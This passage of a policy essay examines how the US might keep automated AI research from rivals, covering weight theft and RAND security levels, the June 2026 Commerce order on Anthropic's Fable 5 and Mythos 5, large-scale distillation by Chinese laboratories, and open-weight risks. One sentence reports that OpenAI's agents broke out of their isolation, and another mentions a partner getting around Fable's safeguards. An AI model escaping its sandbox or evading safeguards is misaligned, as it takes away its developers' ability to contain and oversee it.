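A thief who copied an automated researcher would catch up with the leader, then fall behind again if they had fewer chips. If progress accelerated, the same theft would be worth more later. In the earlier example of two countries six months apart, a follower that stole the leader's model in month 17 would gain progress that would take 26 months at today's speed.

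The US first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new classification, 4E091, covered what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". *The Open Weight Paradox* gives the threshold as 10^26 training operations, about double what the most advanced models of the time had used, and notes that the rule exempted any model whose weights were already public.

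That threshold is outdated, since it would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Any threshold based on training compute covers less as methods improve, and full automation would probably make them improve faster.

BIS never enforced the rule, and Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS formally removed in November 2026. The removal probably made little difference to China's access to the best closed American models, since their developers don't want to give them to Chinese competitors. The control would have mattered more to an American company that wanted to run its model in a foreign data center.

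A licence requirement does not stop a thief in any case. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the most capable attacker that each could probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional attackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. those states' top-priority operations.

A fully automated researcher would be a top-priority target for any government that believed it would be decisive, so its developer would need RAND's fifth security level. RAND did not expect companies to reach that level quickly or without government help. Strict isolation also slows research and makes it harder to sell access to the model.

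Under full automation, a laboratory could give far fewer people access to the weights, but it would have to give AI agents access to much of the system to build the next model. OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation this summer, so a developer would have to guard against its own agents as well as foreign spies.

Washington has begun to treat the security of AI models as its own problem. In June, Senator Jim Banks asked officials to consider how the US could protect model weights from theft by China and others, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). The same month, President Trump signed a memorandum that tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster while protecting frontier models from foreign adversaries (The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*). Better security seems the most useful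 measure in this area because it needs no agreement from China and would also help against criminals.

### Access to research agents

A customer who rents a research agent also gets the use of the chips it runs on. If a Chinese laboratory spent $600 a day on rented agents for each of 1,000 researchers, roughly what the median OpenAI researcher uses, it would pay $150 million over 250 working days, or about 2% of what DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round.

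Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already use American models as tools for their AI research. In a September advisory on distillation, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used Anthropic's coding agent to write, analyse and refine its internal software. American companies restrict access from China, but the agencies describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that gets around those limits.

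A developer can avoid the problem by not selling its automated researcher. It would lose revenue, but it would gain more from its own research if the system sped up progress. Restrictions on customers therefore matter most during partial automation, when companies still sell nearly everything they have.

#### The order of June 2026

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside the US and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

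Nationality matters because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California gives controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Commerce claimed authority on two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict all foreigners.

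The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix them or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. Neither side's account concerned automated AI research.

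Two weeks later, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then.

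#### Is using a model an export?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using the model counts as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, but someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

Commerce could answer that a customer can extract a model's abilities by distilling its outputs. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes finished programs. This comparison is good legally but weaker on security, because laboratories have already distilled models on a large scale.

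Commerce might instead treat each dangerous answer as controlled technical information. This would fit a model that wrote instructions for a controlled weapon. But export rules assume that a known sender passes fixed information to a known recipient, as an essay in Just Security points out. A model writes new answers on demand, for people it may not be able to identify.

Even a clear law restricting access by nationality would be hard to enforce. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that customers can disguise their location with a commercial VPN, and that nothing in the order stopped an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad. A rule based on which company is paying, with checks on heavy users, would be more practical. It would miss some small customers, but a laboratory that wanted thousands of research agents would find it much harder to hide.

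The order shows that the US government can cut off access to a model within hours. But it was imprecise, since Americans lost access too, and one customer with staff in Canada sued. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open model and promoted it as free of borders, according to Lawfare.

### Distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible answer. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, people now use the word more loosely for training a weaker model on a stronger one's written answers. Developers routinely and legitimately do this with their own models. The dispute is about companies that violate a competitor's terms by collecting its model's outputs in bulk.

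#### What the recipient gets

In February, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (LawAI). If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be:

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the same rate, a single pass through 32 billion tokens would take about 6,000 chip-hours, or eight hours on 758 chips. Distillation therefore takes little compute for a company that already has a good model, but building that model takes hundreds of times as much. Anthropic accordingly argues that tighter chip limits would also make distillation less effective.

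Those outputs are valuable only because a model can learn from them, since they represent very little labour. An automated researcher produces about 500,000 tokens in a working day, so 32 billion tokens would equal 64,000 working days. If OpenAI's compute can run 20 million automated researchers, as estimated earlier, it could do that much work in under five minutes.

It is uncertain how much of a researcher's ability distillation would transfer. A coding answer comes with a clear result that a student model can imitate, but choosing a good research direction may leave few traces in the text, and the developer can hide the model's reasoning. If a company kept its best system internal, distillers would have no outputs from it to copy.

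#### How important is it?

The US security agencies describe distillation as the "core" of six Chinese companies' strategy: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They say the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

Some of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been public since January of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the list does not explain how DeepSeek built the original R1. The advisory also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and was offline for much of that month, and K3 came out in July. Moonshot would have had to use the data within weeks, which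 is possible for the last stages of training but not for a whole model.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* also calls distillation essential to China's progress, based on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. Some of those papers cover ways to avoid detection, and many of their authors work for the military or the defence industry.

Others think this overstates the role of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that outputs from frontier models give a new model an efficient start in learning to reason, but doubts that Chinese laboratories would slow down much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. Lambert points out in *How distillation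 is used today* that developers can learn from open models instead.

The evidence that distillation happened on a large scale is much stronger than the evidence that Chinese progress depended on it. Most of the detailed evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused. A laboratory that ran thousands of fake accounts probably expected some benefit, but saving a few months of work would be reason enough. If distillation explained most of the progress, cutting it off should lengthen China's lag by much more than a few months.

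#### The White House memo and the House bill

In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised to share information with American companies, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Kratsios conceded that the distilled models do not match the full abilities of the originals. He also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

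A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible for the attacks and the networks that sell them fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers, and officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their property.

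The bill would require the government to assess how much each laboratory relies on distillation, which the public record does not yet show, according to *Just Security*. This assessment may be the bill's most useful part, because officials could then punish a company in proportion to what it had gained. The penalties could also affect American cloud providers and companies that have built products on Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the US had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation.

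Developers are already protecting their models without waiting for new laws. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing Claude's side of past conversations in ways that could expose its reasoning. The security agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, though an honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers. Companies could spot fake accounts sooner by sharing what they know, but many hesitate because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

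### Ideas and researchers

A useful idea can fit in a few sentences. For example, learning to "train on better-filtered data" or "keep this part of the model at lower precision" may save a follower months of experiments. The follower still needs chips to train and run its own model, so an idea mostly reduces the compute it needs rather than giving it a workforce.

At today's pace, secret methods give a modest advantage. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the starting rate in the example of two countries six months apart, six months of secret methods are equivalent to having about 2.5 times as much compute. That is much less than the 7-to-1 American advantage in chips. But by month 17 of that example, the leader is 5.7 doublings ahead, so its secret methods would be equivalent to having about 50 times as much compute. Full automation could therefore make secret methods a larger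 advantage than chips.

Fully automated research might make AI secrets easier to keep. Today thousands of people know how frontier models work, and they can leak what they know when they change jobs, attend conferences or talk to friends. In a fully automated laboratory, AI systems would make most discoveries and only a few people might understand them. But every method would also be written down in one place, where spies could find it.

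Export law does little to restrict models and research knowledge. It generally exempts published information and covers unpublished knowledge only if it counts as controlled technology. Now that 4E091 is gone, no entry written for AI weights can trigger the deemed-export rule. A government could restore one, but it would then have to decide what foreign staff may see.

Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights would mainly affect a developer's own foreign researchers, possibly including those needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over time, the control would make it very difficult to recruit foreign talent. A researcher turned away from an American laboratory might take their skills to a Chinese one.

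People still supply most of the judgement in AI research, so excluding foreign researchers now would also slow the American effort when advocates of controls say speed matters most. After full automation, the US would need those researchers less, but excluding them might protect little because most of the valuable knowledge might by then be in the models. Limiting each employee to the secrets their job requires, regardless of nationality, would protect more information while excluding fewer people.

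### Open models and publication

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help, but only if they apply at the right points. For published models, access to chips is an obvious point to control, because a user still needs chips to run many copies.

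Publishing a model becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more capable. In a November investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP report an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that anyone could remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute. An open model that could do AI research by itself would let any country with enough chips automate its own AI research.

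But American law cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing open models, and restricting only American ones would send more users to Chinese ones. The committees found that American companies already use Chinese open models widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. Openness also lets outside researchers study models and find flaws, and gives small companies an alternative to a few large suppliers.

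Requiring a licence to publish model weights would also raise constitutional questions. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. A narrow rule for models that can automate most AI research would be easier to defend than a general one. The government would need to test such models before release, because a licence would be useless once the weights were public.

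### China's own restrictions

China also has technology it does not want to lose. In 2026 it ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents that began in China and later moved to Singapore. The order shows that moving a company's headquarters abroad does not necessarily put its technology beyond Beijing's reach. It is harder to enforce than a ban on a future sale, because Meta's engineers will still know what they learned from Manus's staff even if Meta returns the shares and code.

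Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House committees. This would reverse part of its current strategy, since China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Some Chinese developers already require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. Companies that depend on Chinese open models could keep the versions they had downloaded but might not get later ones.

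Chinese limits on releasing advanced models would slow their spread to everyone, including rivals and criminals. The limits would also make it harder for outsiders to see how far Chinese laboratories have automated their research, because a published model is one of the few things a foreign government can test for itself. If the US punishes Chinese developers for distillation, China may impose those limits sooner. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China warned in September of "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain its AI models.
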